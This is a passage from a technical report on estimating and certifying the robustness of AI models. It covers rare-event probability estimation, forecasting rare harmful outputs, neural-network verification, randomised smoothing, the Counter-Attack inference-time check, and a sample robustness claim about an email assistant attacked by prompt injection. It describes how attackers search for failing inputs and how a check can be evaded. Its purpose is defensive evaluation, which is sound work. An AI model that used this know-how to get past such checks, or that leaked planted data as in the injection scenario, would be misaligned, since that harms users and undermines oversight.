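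Wu and Hilton produced that ranking after adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. They made the adjustment partly because many estimates were zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the unadjusted estimates on the same three models. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

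Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of the survivors, and repeats. If half survive each round, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered from token to token. A developer who is most worried about underestimating a risk might still prefer recombination, because it errs on the high side.

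When importance sampling gives an estimate of zero, the search has found nothing, just as in a clean result from adversarial training. This is why Wu and Hilton are interested in the other kind of method, even though it did worse in their tests. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate at $2^{-256}$. ARC's plan to train models against an estimated probability of catastrophic failure depends on finding a similar estimate for harmful behaviour. So far, researchers have tested these methods only on small transformers, with single tokens as the rare event.

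Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to larger models and whole answers. For each fixed request, they estimated how often a randomly sampled answer would be harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, the single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but at least one of 10,000 random answers was harmful for 74.0% of them.

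To estimate the small probability that a model complies with a request, researchers changed the model's activations so that it complied more readily, collected answers from this altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000. But seemingly minor changes to a request's wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate that is accurate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

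### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, dealt with this variation between requests by extrapolating from the most dangerous ones. For each request in a test set, they measured the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values of $p$, with $-\ln(-\ln p)$ on one axis and the logarithm of the number of requests on the other.

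On such a line, the exponent of the highest $p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a $p$ of about $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is $10^{-4.5}$ for the worst of 10,000 requests and about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400, for the worst of 100,000.

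Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst request were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

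These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a behaviour absent from testing will probably appear in use. They covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, but deployed models handle billions of requests a day. The experiments also drew the test requests and later requests from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model. The forecasts can therefore support a claim about how often a behaviour will occur, but an adaptive attacker may do far better than the worst request they predict.

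### Proving that no allowed input fails

A certificate is a proof, absolute or with a stated probability, that no allowed input makes the model fail in a given case. The case is usually one test image together with all small changes to it. A verifier looks for a certificate like this:

1. Write the failure as a condition on the output, for example that a wrong label's score exceeds the right one's.
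2. Calculate a range that each unit's value must stay within for all allowed inputs, layer by layer.
3. If the resulting range for the output excludes failure, stop: the case is proved.
4. Otherwise, split the problem in two, for instance by treating separately the inputs that switch a certain ReLU on and those that leave it off. Repeat from step 2 for each half.
5. If an actual failing input turns up, stop: the claim is false.

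Suppose the right label leads by $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x + 0.5$ and the attacker can choose any $x$ from $-1$ to $1$. If we bound $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ between 0 and 1 and $x$ between $-1$ and 1 separately, we can show only that the lead is at least $-0.5$. If we instead split the range at $x = 0$, the lead is exactly 0.5 when the ReLU is on, and $0.5 - x$, which is at least 0.5, when it's off. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many allowed inputs, so the attacker can't change the label.

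Each split can double the number of cases, and for large networks the verifier often runs out of time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which always give an answer eventually, from conservative ones, which may fail to certify a safe input. A verifier that stops after step 3 is conservative in this sense.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition of the yearly competition, in which verifiers earned 10 points for a correct proof or a real failing input and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The table lists some of the test problems, though verifiers did not necessarily solve every case.

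| Problem | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

Parameter counts alone make verifiers look more capable than they are. A network with 67 million parameters but only two inputs is much easier to verify than its size suggests, because the verifier can divide up the input space directly. For the vision transformers, the attacker could change each pixel value by only 1/255, compared with the usual limit of 8/255. For larger networks, one competitor replaced strict proof with a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

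The story generator in Redwood's 2022 experiment had 2.7 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as VGG-16, and leading language models are far larger.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which returns the label that the original gives most often when someone adds random noise to the image. For one image, the procedure goes like this:

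1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, and note the label that the original classifier gives most often.
2. Repeat with fresh noise, and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit $p_A$ on the label's true probability, at a chosen confidence level.
4. If $p_A$ is above ½, certify that no change of length less than $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ alters the smoothed classifier's label. Otherwise, decline to answer.

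Here $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$.

When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. The proof considers the worst case, which is the classifier that gives the label with probability $p_A$ on the old cloud and as rarely as possible on the new one. This classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. A shift of length $r$ lowers its probability of giving the label to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to about 91%, and the probability reaches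 50% at the certified radius. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ gives the label at least as often after the shift, so the bound holds whatever the attacker's method or computing power.

The number of noisy copies limits the radius. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when $\sigma = 0.5$. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is only about 1.9. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

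Cohen and colleagues certified classifiers for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

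A radius of 1.0 allows 1,000 pixel values to change by 8 out of 255. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of an image by 8 makes a change of length 12, far outside any radius in the table. These results date from 2019, but the certificate has the same form for any network.

A model's worst-case accuracy is the share of images it gets right under every allowed change. It is at least the model's certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under any attack. For the digit classifier that Wong and colleagues verified, these two figures were less than one percentage point apart. The 74% accuracy under attack that Bartoldson and colleagues reached on small colour photographs is only an upper limit. A better attack could lower it, and no attack can establish a lower limit.

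### Checking each input as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack performs verification when the classifier is used rather than during training. For each input, the system runs an attack to search for another input within a distance $\varepsilon$ that has a different label. If the attack finds one, the system flags the original input for a person or a slower model to handle. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's answer.

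The guarantee holds because distance is the same in both directions. Suppose an attacker changes an image $x$ into $x'$, which lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and gets a wrong label. The system then uses an exact attack to search for an image within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$ that has a different label. The attack will find $x$ or something closer, so the system flags $x'$. If $x$ itself would have passed the check, the attacker needs a change of more than $2\varepsilon$ to avoid being flagged, because the regions around the two images would each have a single, different label and so can't overlap.

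To get past the check, an attacker must find an input with the wrong label such that every input near it has that label too. This has the form "is there an x such that for all y?", and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete when the attacker may go beyond $\varepsilon$. Running the check is only NP-hard, so the defender has the easier problem, the reverse of robust training. Like the other hardness theorems, this one covers the worst case, and particular attacks can still be easy. For example, an attacker who may change the image a great deal can substitute a clear picture of something else.

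Counter-Attack's full guarantee needs an exact attack on every input, and exact attacks were too slow for a sizeable share of images even on networks with at most 80,000 parameters. Using a heuristic attack instead lets some unsafe inputs through, though every flag is still correct. A conservative verifier lets no unsafe inputs through but flags some safe ones. Counter-Attack also can't make a fragile model useful, because it will flag most inputs. For these reasons, Marro and Lombardi present it mainly as a proof that defences at inference time can escape the asymmetry.

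### Harms that nobody can define exactly

All these proofs need a precise definition of failure. "The label changes" is precise, but many people object that no formula captures "harmful advice" or "a deceptive reply", and conclude that universal claims about language models are impossible in principle. The allowed inputs can be defined exactly, for example as "any text of up to 10,000 words", so the difficulty is in defining which outputs count as failures.

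Redwood chose injuries as the category partly because ordinary people could recognise them, but its boundaries were still unclear. Contractors could submit a handwritten snippet only if they believed it was injurious, yet labellers classed 46% of the resulting training examples as injurious. One snippet that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had already died.

The objection has less force against search and rate claims, because people only have to judge the outputs that occur, case by case. A proof about every input needs the definition in advance.

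Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to define failure. "The model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES". This definition is exact enough for a proof, at least in principle. But the proof would be about GPT-4's verdicts, so an output that GPT-4 wrongly approves would not count as a failure. The developer would still need evidence that GPT-4's verdicts are reliable, and for real harms this evidence can only come from searches and samples. An argument that relies partly on samples, even if the rest is proved, supports only a claim about how often the model fails.

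However, a definition only has to include every harmful output, and it may include harmless ones too. Redwood's strict threshold discarded about a quarter of harmless snippets, but raters still found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. Some harms also fit within a simple definition. If an assistant must never send money to an unapproved account, ordinary software can block every such transfer whatever the model outputs, so nobody needs to verify the network. Proof is therefore possible for some serious harms, mostly those that consist of a definite action, but it is much harder for harms that depend on what a text means to its reader.

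### Wording a claim

For most uses of a large language model, the strongest honest statement combines a search claim with a rate claim. It should name the threat model, the definition of failure, the search, the budget and the date. The date matters because later attackers may be stronger, and the budget should include the number of attempts. A developer of an email assistant might write:

> Between 1 and 20 November 2026, the developer tested version 4.1 of the assistant with its released filters on. The attacker could put any text of up to 2,000 words into one email that the assistant read, but could not change the user's request. A failure was any outgoing message that contained a code planted in the user's other emails, in plain text or in one of 12 listed encodings. The developer trained new attackers against this version from three starting points, using $10^{22}$ FLOPs in total. The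 strongest attacker then had 200 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, drawn at random from a collection that neither the assistant nor the attackers had trained on. No attempt succeeded. The developer is 95% confident that this attacker would succeed on fewer than 0.3% of tasks from this collection within 200 attempts per task. Ten specialists also spent 40 hours each attacking the same version and found no failure. These results do not cover longer texts, other kinds of failure or stronger attackers. The developer will repeat the tests by May 2027, or sooner if someone releases a much more capable open model.
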